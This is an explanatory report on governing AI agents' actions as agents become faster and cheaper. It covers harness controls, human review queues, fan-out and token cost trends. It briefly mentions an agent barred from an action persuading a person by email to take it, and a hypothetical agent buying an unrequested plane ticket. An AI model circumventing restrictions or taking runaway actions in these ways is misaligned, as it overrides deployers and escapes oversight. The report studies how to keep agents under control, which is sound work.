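# Governing the actions of AI agents as they become faster and cheaper

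## What AI agents do and what governing their actions means

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can take many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. A language model on its own produces only text, but with tools an agent can run commands on a computer, edit files, change records in a database, send messages and spend money. Organisations already use agents to write software, process documents and handle customers' queries. Governing an agent's actions means deciding what it may do with its tools, who sees what it does and who can stop it. This is difficult because agents act quickly and cheaply, while the people responsible for them can check only a limited number of actions in a day.

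### One task through the loop

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes the loop as a repeating cycle in which the agent plans, acts and observes the outcome. The study uses "plans" to mean only that the model produces output that would count as planning if a person had written it.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives an example in its developer documentation. A programmer asks the agent to fix the failing tests for one file of a program. (Tests are short programs that check whether other code works.) The agent goes through the loop four times.

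| Pass | What the model requests | What comes back | Does it change anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run the tests | Three failures | Possibly: a command can write files or records as it runs |
| 2 | Read the file and its tests | The contents of both | No |
| 3 | Edit the file, then run the tests again | All three tests pass | Yes: the file is now different |
| 4 | No tool; the model writes a closing message | Nothing | No |

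The loop ends at the fourth pass because the model's reply contains no request for a tool. Only the edit was certain to change something. The test runs might also have done so, since a command can do almost anything the user's account permits. Anthropic's software treats commands with the same caution as edits. It can run read-only tools at the same time, but it runs edits and commands one after another so that they do not interfere with each other.

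The model only produces text that names a tool and the inputs for it. A separate program, which engineers call the harness, carries out the request. Many controls on agents apply before the harness does so, when it can compare the request with a rule, ask a person, or refuse. In Anthropic's software, the model receives a refusal as the result of its request, and it typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed.

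A run of four passes is short. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an account of OpenAI's coding agent, Bolin (2026) notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it returns control to the user. Its main output is often the code it has written or edited on the user's machine, rather than its closing message. A user who reads only that message has read a description of the changes without seeing them.

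### Actions, deployers and runaway actions

An *action*, which engineers also call a tool call, is one use of a tool by an agent, such as a command, a database write, a message or a payment. The programmer's request led to five actions, and only one was sure to change anything. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) write in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that a read-only step may need no interruption, while a step that changes something may need confirmation before it runs. But reading can also do harm, because an agent that reads a confidential file can pass on its contents in the next message it sends.

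A *subagent* is an agent that another agent starts in order to do part of its task, and several can work at once. In Anthropic's software, each subagent returns only its final response, so the agent that started it receives a summary but not the steps the subagent took.

The *deployer* is the person or organisation that puts an agent to work and gives it access. In the example this is the programmer, and in a business it is usually the firm that connects the agent to its records and accounts. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, uses the word more narrowly, for whoever builds and operates the system around a model. It treats the user who sets the goal and the developer who trained the model as separate parties.

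In a hypothetical example from the same authors, a user who does not live in Japan tells an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. This is a *runaway action*, meaning an action or series of actions that goes beyond what the deployer intended and continues or completes before anyone stops it. If the user had caught the booking in time, it would have been a mistake but not a runaway action.

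An *unmonitored agent* is one whose actions no person or system examines in time to intervene. For example, a firm may read a complete record of its agent's actions every morning, but if the agent sends a payment overnight, it is unmonitored because the firm sees the payment too late to stop it.

### Governing actions, training models and filtering text

Several parties could have prevented the plane ticket purchase. The developer could have trained a more reliable model. Without any change to the model's training, the company running the agent could have required approval before any purchase, the user could have not given the agent the ability to make purchases, and the airline could have required a human's consent.

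Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) divides an agent into four parts: the model; the harness, which includes the instructions and limits the model works under; the tools, such as a calendar or expense software; and the environment, meaning where the agent runs and which files and systems it can reach. Training changes the model, while governing an agent's actions mostly involves the other three parts. When an agent files receipts from a business trip, for example, training shapes how well the model reads them and whether it tends to ask when a hotel bill exceeds the company's cap. A rule in the harness can flag every claim above a hundred dollars. If the deployer never connects the expense software, the agent can read the receipts but cannot file them.

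A text filter checks a model's inputs and outputs for content such as abuse or instructions for making weapons. It is poorly suited to judging actions, because the harm in an action depends on what the agent can access. The same delete command may erase a scratch folder on one machine and a customer database on another.

Shavit and colleagues deliberately left training methods out of their proposed practices. They wrote that no developer could guarantee a model's behaviour to downstream businesses and users. Shi and DiFranzo add that a model can do well on a benchmark while the harness around it grants far too much access. They also distinguish oversight, which determines whether an agent proceeds, pauses or stops, from governance in a stricter sense, which makes an organisation responsible for the agent's action and for repairing the damage.

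Training and control overlap. Shavit and colleagues point out that an agent barred from an action could email a person and persuade them to take it instead, so restrictions work less well on a model that wasn't trained to respect them. Training can also produce behavior that looks like a control, as when Anthropic trains Claude to pause and ask about ambiguous requests. This pause is useful, but it happens only if the model produces it, whereas a harness that holds every payment until a person approves it will do so whatever the model outputs.

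### The argument in premises

The case for treating the government of actions as a problem of its own, and a growing one, runs as follows.

1. As agents become cheaper and faster, they take more actions.
2. Some share of those actions goes wrong.
3. The human attention available for checking them is nearly fixed.
4. Therefore either a growing share of actions goes unchecked, or oversight has to change its form.

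If agents take more actions but staff can't check more of them, more harmful actions are likely to go unchecked. Suppose a firm's agents take 1,000 actions a day, one in a thousand is harmful, and staff can check 200 picked at random. On average, 0.8 harmful actions a day go unchecked. If the agents take 10,000 actions a day with the same harmful share, staff can check only one in fifty, and the average rises to 9.8. The average is p × (N − C), where N is the number of actions, C is the number staff can check, and p is the harmful share. To keep the average at 0.8 with 10,000 actions a day, the harmful share would have to fall to about one in 12,000.

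In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow, while the cost of verifying the result stays tied to human time. They call work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify the "runaway risk zone". They argue that competition pushes firms into this zone because each firm keeps the gains from unverified work but shares the risk with everyone else. Their theoretical model makes the argument more precise but doesn't test it.

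Each premise could be weaker than it looks. Usage records can help test the claim that agents will take more actions. If use levelled off while prices fell, or if nearly all the growth were in reading and searching, the number of actions worth checking might stay manageable. The evidence so far suggests otherwise. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the company's coding agent was working on its own for longer.

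Nobody expects the share of bad actions to reach zero, but it needs to fall as fast as the volume of actions rises. Tracking incidents per thousand actions over time would show whether it does. Long tasks make this harder because, as Shavit and colleagues observed, rare failures add up over a long sequence. If one action in a thousand goes wrong, and errors are independent of one another, a task of a hundred actions has nearly a one in ten chance of containing at least one error. Even if error rates fell fast enough in programming, they might not in other work. Reid and colleagues regard software as something of an exception, since a program can check the output and errors surface quickly, while checking legal work takes a qualified practitioner.

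There are two objections to the premise about attention. First, firms can hire more reviewers or get more out of each hour of review. Anthropic's coding agent, for example, can show its whole plan for approval at the start instead of asking for approval at every step. If people caught as many bad actions by reading plans as by reading steps, the same amount of attention would cover many more actions. Second, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the premise is too optimistic, because extended use of AI wears down the skills that checking requires and so shrinks the supply of competent attention. It is a position paper that relies heavily on studies of older automation and chat assistants. Studies that followed the same reviewers of agents over months would be a better test.

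Even if all three premises hold, how worrying the conclusion is depends on how much harm an unchecked action can do. If deployers could undo most actions, it would matter less if they checked them late. The legal study *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that rollbacks and emergency stops may fail with agents, and that some actions may be impossible to undo. Deployers could also limit the number of actions, but the agent would then have less of the autonomy they wanted it for.

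Oversight could "change its form" in several ways. Shi and DiFranzo describe checking as moving into the system around the agent, with someone setting permissions beforehand, the system keeping evidence during the run, and someone validating the result and repairing any damage afterwards. They examined 63 public papers and documents about agents and found monitoring records clearly visible in 37, the placement of checkpoints in 6 and means of recovery in 2. The sample was hand-picked and covers only what builders and researchers publish, but in public at least, they have written far more about recording actions than about stopping or reversing them. Oversight could also change by having AI do the checking. Catalini and colleagues object that this creates false confidence, because the checker may share the agent's blind spots. Tests in which automated reviewers caught dangerous actions that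 the agent's own model failed to recognise would weaken that objection and make the broader argument much less convincing.

### How the argument spread

When Shavit and colleagues wrote in 2023, AI systems could complete only a limited range of real tasks, and their paper was largely preparation for something still to come. They proposed seven practices:

1. Evaluate whether the agent suits the task, with priority for high-risk actions such as payments.
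2. Constrain what the agent can do, and require a person's approval for the most consequential actions.
3. Set sensible default behaviours, such as not spending the user's money unasked.
4. Make the agent's activity legible, with a ledger of its actions and a view of its reasoning.
5. Monitor the agent automatically, with a second AI system that reviews the first.
6. Make actions attributable, so that others can trace an agent to a responsible person.
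7. Keep the agent interruptible, so that its user can shut it down along with any subagents it has started.

"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" anticipated where human checking would fail. Users with many approvals to grant have less time to consider each one, and people may be unable to read an agent's logs as quickly or as widely as they would like. In computer security, the paper argued, defenders can rely on people to monitor attacks because the number of human attackers limits the number of attacks. Agents could remove that limit, and defence would suffer if monitoring proved harder to automate than attacking. The paper also warned that its seven practices would not be enough on their own, and that none of them protects an agent from hijacking.

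*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) stated the premises more generally. As agents become more capable, faster and cheaper, delegating tasks to them becomes easier and more competitive. With no person in the loop, an agent may then take several consequential actions in quick succession before anyone notices. The paper proposed gathering better information about agents, including activity logs. Its warning was also a forecast, since agents at the time sometimes failed at simple tasks. Reid and colleagues date the start of the rapid rise in agents' abilities to late 2024.

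By then the companies that build agents had begun to sell them widely, and they took up the argument in their own publications. In August 2025 Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* called the balance between autonomy and human oversight a central tension in agent design. Companies that sell controls for agents took up the argument too. That October, when the security company Rubrik launched a product that monitors agents, enforces limits on them and undoes their mistakes, its chief executive, Bipul Sinha, said that agents could cause "10x the damage in 1/10 of the time" (Rubrik, 2025). He repeated the line two months later in *Faster agents, bigger blast radius* (2025), an interview with SiliconANGLE, which disclosed that Rubrik had sponsored the segment.

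A seller's interest does not make the argument wrong, and Shi and DiFranzo, who work at a university, make a similar one. Companies that sell agents also have an interest, but theirs is in persuading customers that agents can be governed. Sinha's figures of tenfold damage and a tenth of the time deserve less credit than the reasoning, because neither the press release nor the published account of the interview gives a measurement to support them.

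## How falling cost and rising speed multiply agent actions

The first premise of the argument is that agents take more actions as they become cheaper and faster. Public figures on agents mostly count users, hours, tokens and dollars, and seldom actions, so testing the premise takes some arithmetic. The number of actions is the product of three factors:

actions = agents running × hours each one runs × actions per hour

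One project has published enough to estimate all three. As The Next Web reported in *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost*, the OpenAI engineer Peter Steinberger ran about 100 copies of Codex, the company's coding agent, for 30 days on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant he had created. The agents sent 7.6 million requests to the model. If all of them ran day and night, for a total of 72,000 hours, each sent about 106 requests an hour, or one every 34 seconds. A request is one pass through the agent's loop and can lead to no action or to several, so requests only approximate actions. Three people oversaw the agents, which together made about 250,000 requests a day. OpenAI covered the bill of $1.3 million, or about 17 cents a request.

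Price, speed and capability affect the three factors differently.

| Factor | If tokens get cheaper | If models get faster | If models get more capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents running | Deployers can afford more | Little direct effect | More tasks are worth giving to an agent |
| Hours each one runs | Deployers can afford longer runs | A given task takes less time | Agents can keep going on longer tasks |
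| Actions per hour | No direct effect | Rises, until the tools are the bottleneck | Could go either way |

### The price of a token

Companies that sell access to models charge by the token, a unit of text that a model reads or writes. Prices are hard to compare over time because the models change too. The usual solution is to track the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that this cost falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. For example, reaching about 27% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, took 43 million output tokens from an OpenAI model in April 2025 and 5 million from a newer model that December. Each token from the newer model cost more, but the total cost still fell about threefold in eight months. An earlier Epoch AI study found declines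 of 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark. The group now regards that study as weak evidence, partly because it did not account for reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) also found a fall by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. They multiplied the number of tokens that models used on each benchmark by the lowest prices available between April 2024 and November 2025. Over the same period, the cost of running the best models of the day rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year because those models were bigger and reasoned for longer.

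*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports a slower decline, based on 21,024 posted prices. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price of any given model fell by only about 7% a year. Adjusted for capability, prices fell by about 40% a year, entirely because new models offered more capability at a similar price. These adjusted prices did not fall between January and July 2026. Zhu also found no clear decline in the adjusted price of completing a task. However, the data covered too few models to test an estimate by Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI that this price has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023.

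These estimates differ mainly because Epoch AI and Gundlach and colleagues follow the cheapest model that can reach a certain score, while Zhu's index covers the whole market. A deployer who stays with one model pays nearly the same from year to year. One who keeps switching to the cheapest adequate model could save a great deal, and one who always wants the best model may pay more. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) similarly found that prices halved every 1.1 years for economy models but followed no steady downward trend for flagships.

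### Why a task can cost more while tokens get cheaper

A task costs the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens, and on long tasks the number of tokens grows faster than the number of actions. The model retains nothing from earlier requests, so the harness sends it the record of the task so far on every pass. The tenth pass, for example, includes the results of the previous nine.

If each pass adds 2,000 tokens to the record, the model reads a total of 2,000 × n(n + 1)/2 tokens over n passes. The table compares a short task with a longer one that an agent takes on after prices have fallen.

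| | Short task, old price | Longer task, new price |
|---|---|---|
| Passes through the loop | 10 | 40 |
| Tokens read | 110,000 | 1,640,000 |
| Price per million tokens | $3.00 | $1.00 |
| Bill | $0.33 | $1.64 |

The price of a token falls by two-thirds, but the bill rises fivefold because the model reads fifteen times as many tokens. Real bills also include the tokens the model writes, and many sellers discount text that their systems have recently processed. Steinberger's agents used about 79,000 tokens per request, as one would expect if most of each request were a record of earlier work. Forty passes is within the range of 20 to 100 turns that Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, an account of a conference talk, gives for an agent's task.

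The number of tokens also varies between models doing the same work. In *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), a test of how agents learn in unfamiliar environments, Kimi K3 did better than Claude Sonnet 5 at a lower total cost, even though it cost more per token. Kimi K3 used 0.56 million tokens per episode, while Sonnet 5 used 0.73 million. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compared models on long research tasks and found mean costs of $3.90 to $89.90 per task. The most expensive model, Opus 4.7, scored 0.790, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.772 for $16.50. Deployers who insist on the best score can pay several times as much for a small improvement.

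In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, the philosopher Toby Ord used a chart from METR, which measures the length of the tasks agents can complete, to estimate what agents cost per hour of work. An hour here means the amount of work that would take a person an hour. At their most economical, the agents cost between $0.40 and $40 an hour, compared with about $120 for a human software engineer. They cost much more near the limit of their ability. OpenAI's o3 cost about $350 an hour on tasks of an hour and a half, and it failed half of them. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so the longer tasks cost about 25 times as much in total, though they were less than three times as long.

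In December 2025, Ord found moderate evidence that the hourly cost of the best agents was rising exponentially. But the chart behind this conclusion covered few models, and its prices for OpenAI's models were estimates that may have been several times too high. Epoch AI objected that Ord had looked only at models that were the best available when they came out. In its illustration, if the fastest price declines continued, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 a year after that. Both could be right, because new abilities may cost more and more when they first appear and then quickly become cheap.

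METR (2026) has since proposed a more direct comparison, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget above which a person achieves more for the money than an agent. The Decoder explains that agents tend to do better on small budgets and people on large ones. Deployers who decide by cost would therefore give agents their small jobs first.

### What speed changes

A faster model raises the number of actions per hour, but only up to a point, because the agent also has to wait for its tools. Suppose the model needs 20 seconds to write each request and the tool needs 10 seconds to carry it out. The agent then takes 120 actions an hour. If the model becomes twice as fast, the agent takes 180 actions an hour, or 50% more. Even if the model wrote instantly, the agent could take no more than 360 actions an hour, because the tool would still need 10 seconds for each one.

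A faster model increases the total number of actions only if the deployer uses the time saved to give the agent more work. An agent that takes 60 actions to fix a program will still take about 60 with a faster model, but it will finish sooner. Even if the total doesn't rise, people have less time to notice a mistake before the next action.

Technology companies are spending heavily on faster inference, the running of trained models. *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (2026) lists two of the larger deals. Cerebras, which designs chips for fast inference, has an agreement with OpenAI for 750 megawatts of capacity, and Nvidia paid $20 billion to license the inference technology of Groq, another chip company.

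Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated in November 2026 that the capacity of AI chips to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while their raw computing power had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. Operators can use that gain to run each agent faster or to run more agents at the same speed.

Buyers may also have to choose between speed and price. Steinberger's bill was $1.3 million with a setting called Fast Mode and would have been about $300,000 without it. Unless Fast Mode makes an agent more than four times as fast, a deployer with a fixed budget and enough separate tasks would get more actions by running more agents without it.

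### Price elasticity

Whether cheaper tokens raise total spending depends on the *price elasticity of demand*, which measures how strongly the quantity people buy responds to the price. Ignoring the minus sign, an elasticity of 0.5 means that a 1% fall in price raises the quantity by about 0.5%. If the elasticity e is constant, halving the price multiplies the quantity by 2^e and total spending by 2^(e − 1).

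| Elasticity | Tokens used after the price halves | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Up 41% | Down 29% |
| 1 | Up 100% | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | Up 183% | Up 41% |

When token prices fall, token use rises at any elasticity above zero, but spending rises only if the elasticity is above one (elastic demand). If it is between zero and one (inelastic demand), a company's AI bill could fall while its agents take more actions than before. Anyone who judges agent activity by spending alone would miss this increase.

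The best public data on demand come from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, found that price had little effect on demand overall. Customers kept using expensive models heavily when those models were better. The exception was a group of cheap, fast models, which people put to so many new uses that total consumption rose sharply. The study calls this a Jevons paradox, after the nineteenth-century economist who argued that more efficient steam engines would increase the use of coal.

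Comparisons between expensive and cheap models mix the effect of price with that of quality. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) points out that isolating the effect of price requires price changes for the same model, and that demand may respond differently to a lasting fall in prices than to a short one. Firms can rebuild their work around agents over several years but not in a week, so the long-run elasticity could be well above what OpenRouter's traffic suggests. The same paper found that two of Google's Gemini models had expanded the market without obviously taking customers from other models, so a new model can create demand as well as shift it between models.

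Many users don't pay by the token. OpenAI lets OpenClaw's users run agents through a $23-a-month subscription, according to The Next Web, so another action costs them nothing until they reach the plan's limit. Anthropic stopped its Pro and Max subscribers from using OpenClaw because it concluded that flat fees could not support agents that make thousands of requests a day. Large companies increasingly pay by the token, and Willison's *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* describes reports of firms surprised by how much their staff's use cost. This suggests that use at these firms has grown faster than prices have fallen.

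### How fast use is growing

The most detailed figures come from OpenAI. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analysed records of Codex use and found that the number of weekly users grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026. Use could still grow much more, since in June fewer than 1% of active individual users of ChatGPT or Codex had used Codex in the previous four weeks, compared with 17.3% of people with business accounts.

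More than a tenth of users also had at least three agents running at once at some point each week. At OpenAI, 28.6% of users had five or more running at once at some point in a week, while about two-thirds of users outside the company never ran more than one at a time.

The hours agents run are growing as well, mostly among the heaviest users. The median OpenAI employee had agents running for 2.5 hours on 11 June 2026. At the 99th percentile, the total was about 71 hours a day, which is possible only because agents run in parallel. That total had risen by nearly 88% since early April. Outside OpenAI, the heaviest users' hours grew by about 25% in organisations and 50% among individuals during the study period.

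OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. Before June, the agents' total running time was still less than the time people worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of tokens a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000.

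With an eight-hour workday, 3.1 agent-workdays is about 25 agent-hours. At the rate of Steinberger's agents, that would be about 2,600 requests per researcher per day. Dividing $600 by Steinberger's 17 cents a request gives about 3,500. These estimates are rough because the researchers used other models and settings, but both suggest thousands of requests per person per day.

In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that coding-agent spending by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the same prices, had recently been doubling roughly every month. Spending can rise without more actions if people switch to a more expensive model or a faster setting. The pace can't last, because monthly doubling would increase spending about 4,000-fold in a year, while the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the last year.

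OpenAI sells Codex, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots to Codex* cautions that all the adoption figures come from the company. Its staff are also unusual, as Johnston and colleagues acknowledge. These employees know the models well, face no limit on use and work close to the people who build the tools. Their habits may indicate how other firms will use agents, but not how soon.

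The figures don't separate actions that change something from actions that only read. But Johnston and colleagues found that people mostly used Codex to produce work, such as fixing code or configuring applications, rather than to get advice, so it is unlikely that nearly all the growth is in harmless reading.

Consumer agents could greatly increase the number of people who use agents. Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) that in December 2026 OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things through the accounts a user connects, all without being asked. Meta's rival agent, Muse, gained more than 10 million accounts in the United States and Canada in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Many of those accounts may be idle,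 but an agent that starts work unprompted can keep running while its owner is busy or asleep.

### Cheaper or more capable?

Most of the measured growth comes from an increase in the number of agents running, as more people use them and some run several at once. The second-largest source is agents running for longer. There is no comparable public data series for actions per hour, so the effect of speed on the total number of actions is the least certain part of the premise.

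Falling prices explain little of the growth inside OpenAI, where use was already cheap enough that employees weren't holding back to save money. Between November 2025 and June 2026, the number of tokens the median employee generated each month rose at least tenfold in every job function and more than fiftyfold among researchers. Other possible causes are that the company had more computing power to offer and trained its staff to use agents.

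Outside OpenAI, prices could have mattered more, but they don't explain the growth well. If the cost of a given capability falls tenfold a year, the top of Epoch AI's range, it falls about 2.6-fold in five months. That drop alone would multiply the number of Codex users by five only if the price elasticity of demand were about 1.7, and demand was inelastic in the OpenRouter study. By Zhu's index, prices didn't fall at all in those months. Easier access is a better rival explanation, since OpenAI also launched desktop apps and opened Codex to people on free plans as use grew.

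People are giving agents longer tasks, apparently because the agents have become more capable. In December 2025, 2.1% of individual Codex users made at least one request that would have taken an experienced person eight hours or more. By May 2026, 25.6% did, according to estimates by an automated classifier. OpenAI attributes this shift to the agent's growing ability to work independently. Its researchers' agents also succeeded more often between January and July, although people still had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Willison (2026) guesses that a jump in the researchers' spending in late July came when they gained access to a more capable model.

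The two explanations overlap. In Zhu's index, the whole fall in price came from better models being released at similar prices, so a buyer could describe the same change as "cheaper" or "more capable". But when a model can do something that no earlier model could do at any price, the explanation is greater capability, not lower price. The growth in day-long tasks looks more like this second case.

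Price mainly affects how widely heavy use spreads. At $600 a day, a researcher's agents would cost an outside firm about $150,000 over 250 working days, which few employers would pay for every member of staff. If the cost of the same capability fell five- to tenfold in a year, those agents would cost between $15,000 and $30,000, and many more firms could afford them. A pause in price cuts would slow that spread but would not necessarily stop the growth in actions, which continued through the first half of 2026 while Zhu's index stayed flat.

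## Why human review does not grow with the number of actions

A firm whose agents take more actions can keep checking the same share of them only if it adds reviewers at the same rate or each check gets quicker. The number of reviewers it needs is

reviewers = actions per hour × share sent for review × minutes per check ÷ 60

Suppose a firm runs 50 agents, each taking 40 checkable actions an hour, and a person needs 1.5 minutes to check one. Checking each hour's 2,000 actions takes 3,000 minutes, so the firm needs 50 full-time reviewers, or one per agent. A single reviewer can check 40 actions an hour, or 2% of the total. If the agents run day and night, the firm needs three shifts of reviewers.

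In the OpenClaw project, three people oversaw about 250,000 model requests a day. If each request counted as one action, checking them all at 90 seconds each would take 6,250 hours a day, or about 780 people working eight-hour shifts. Three people working the same shifts could have checked about 0.4% of the requests.

Cheaper and faster models do little to shorten the time a person needs to check an agent's action. According to Mitchell and colleagues, a person who approves an agent's step has to judge it as an expert in the task would, foresee unintended results, follow the agent's plan, and remember its goal, its current state and what it has already done. Longer tasks make this harder because the reviewer has more history to remember. Good displays and automatic tests can help, but someone has to build them for each kind of work.

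Errors that reviewers miss also create work later. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) counts the time spent repairing them as part of the human time each task takes. Suppose reviewers miss an error in 2% of the actions they check, and each error takes the same team an hour to repair. Repairs then add an average of 1.2 minutes per action, and the firm needs 90 people instead of 50.

### What happens when requests outpace reviewers

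If 50 requests arrive every hour and a reviewer clears 40, ten more are waiting at the end of each hour. After eight hours, 80 are waiting, and a new request waits two hours. The queue keeps growing as long as requests arrive faster than the reviewer clears them.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for institutions that review AI output, sets out the general result that if actions arrive faster on average than a fixed review capacity can handle, the backlog and the delay grow without bound. If arrivals also grow at a compound rate, the share that people can review falls towards zero. For example, if the firm's actions double every year and it hires nobody, its lone reviewer covers 2% of them, then 1%, then 0.5%. If it instead increases review staff by 10% a year, coverage still falls to 1.1% after the first year, rather than 1%.

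Waits become long well before the queue reaches this point. Requests arrive at irregular times, so a busy reviewer has few idle moments in which to catch up. Bartolucci and Vivo use a standard formula from queueing theory:

average wait = ρ ÷ (1 − ρ) × (1 + c²) ÷ 2 × average time per check

Here ρ is utilisation, the share of the reviewer's time that incoming work takes up, and c² measures how much the checks vary in length. The table assumes random arrivals, c² = 1 and one reviewer who averages 1.5 minutes per check.

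| Requests per hour | Utilisation | Average wait before the check starts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 1.5 minutes |
| 32 | 80% | 6 minutes |
| 36 | 90% | 13.5 minutes |
| 39 | 97.5% | 58.5 minutes |
| 40 or more | 100% or more | Grows without limit |

An increase from 36 to 39 requests an hour is only 8%, but it more than quadruples the wait. A team that shares one queue has shorter waits at the same utilisation, but it reaches the same limit at 100%.

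The longest acceptable wait depends on the action. *SARC* (2026), a framework for building rules into the software around an agent, calls a review "structurally too slow" if the wait is longer than the time during which the action can still be undone without added cost, even if the queue is stable. In its worked example, the system holds any purchase order of €50,000 or more for up to 600 seconds and refuses it if nobody has decided by then. With the reviewer in the table, the average wait would pass 600 seconds at about 35 requests an hour.

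Refusing late requests stops the queue from growing forever, but the agents then get less done. The alternative is to let more actions through unchecked. Bartolucci and Vivo's model predicts that reviewers will gradually do this without being told to. As the queue lengthens, each minute spent on one item delays more items, so a reviewer trying to keep total losses down checks only the riskier-looking items and spends less time even on those. The paper derives this mathematically for a rational reviewer and does not test it on real reviewers.

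### How many agents one person can supervise

People don't have to check every action to supervise an agent. They can start it, leave it alone and come back when it needs help. Robotics researchers have studied how many machines one person can manage in this way. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call this number the *fan-out*. Applied to agents, their formula is

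fan-out = (time an agent runs unattended + attention it then needs) ÷ attention it needs

If an agent runs for 18 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention, one person can supervise (18 + 2) ÷ 2 = 10 agents. If the agent becomes twice as fast, it needs attention after 9 minutes. Each intervention still takes 2 minutes, so one person can supervise only (9 + 2) ÷ 2 = 5.5 agents. Those 5.5 agents do as much work as 11 of the slower ones, so doubling the speed raises the amount of work one person can supervise by only a tenth.

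Greater reliability raises the fan-out instead. If the original agent could do twice as much work before needing help, it would run for 36 minutes and the fan-out would be 19. An agent that is both twice as fast and twice as reliable in this sense would again run for 18 minutes, with a fan-out of 10. So one person can keep supervising the same number of agents only if reliability improves as fast as speed does.

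In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood tested the idea by having people race to search simulated mazes with teams of robots. When the simplest robots, which stopped at every obstacle, moved twice as fast, the average number a person could keep active fell from 2.54 to 1.21. For robots that could bounce off obstacles, it fell from 4.44 to 3.11. In another set of races, participants kept an average of 1.46 simple robots active, 2.94 bouncing robots, and 5.11 robots that could plan a route around nearby obstacles.

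The experiments also showed that the formula is too simple. Olsen and Wood think the attention a robot needs has four parts: working out which robot needs help, remembering what it was doing, solving its problem and giving the command. The first two probably take longer when there are more robots. People may also have more to catch up on when agents are more capable. An agent that runs for 36 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of attention has a fan-out of 10, the same as one that runs for 18 minutes and needs 2.

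Programmers report numbers in the same range. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) quotes developers who describe running three to eight agents at once. In *ParallelPilot* (2026), a controlled study of 16 developers, an interface that helped them plan and track parallel work let them run more agents with less effort, but some felt they knew the code less well once the tool did the tracking for them.

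Fan-out measures how many agents a person can keep productive, which may be more than the person can keep safe. Olsen and Wood's robots stopped when they were stuck and never crashed. An agent that has misunderstood its task may instead carry on, and at 40 actions an hour it would take 12 actions in its 18 unattended minutes. It helps if the agent stops to ask. Anthropic found that on complex tasks its coding agent asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, but cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

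### Why speed matters even if the error rate stays the same

The damage an agent can do before someone stops it depends on how much it does in that time:

expected loss before a stop = actions per minute × minutes until stopped × share that do harm × loss per harmful action

Suppose an agent takes 2 actions a minute, one in a hundred causes $500 of damage, and someone stops it after 30 minutes. By then it has taken 60 actions, and the expected loss is $300. At 20 actions a minute, the expected loss is $3,000. The chance of damage per action is the same, but the agent takes ten times as many actions before the person stops it. To keep the expected loss at $300, someone would have to stop the faster agent within 3 minutes.

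A faster agent can do more damage before someone stops it. If a job takes 600 actions and someone steps in after 30 minutes, an agent that takes 2 actions a minute still has 540 left, while one that takes 20 a minute has just finished. If nobody would have stepped in, both agents would do the same damage.

Higher volume can also make reviewers slower to stop an agent. Suppose people review actions afterwards and the agents keep working in the meantime. When the reviewer in the earlier table goes from 20 to 36 requests an hour, the average time from request to finished check rises from 3 minutes to 15. If the agents' actions increase in the same proportion, the agents take 1.8 times as many actions per minute for five times as long, so the expected loss is nine times as large.

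The formula gives an average, which can hide rare but very large losses. It also needs a realistic figure for the share of actions that do harm. An agent that has gone wrong may repeat the same mistake, so that share could be far above its usual level in the minutes before someone stops the agent.

### Cheap actions and expensive checks

A request in the OpenClaw project cost about 17 cents. At $120 an hour, the rate Ord used for a software engineer, a 1.5-minute human check costs $3, almost 18 times as much. If the price of a request fell tenfold, to 1.7 cents, the combined cost of the request and the check would only fall from $3.17 to about $3.02.

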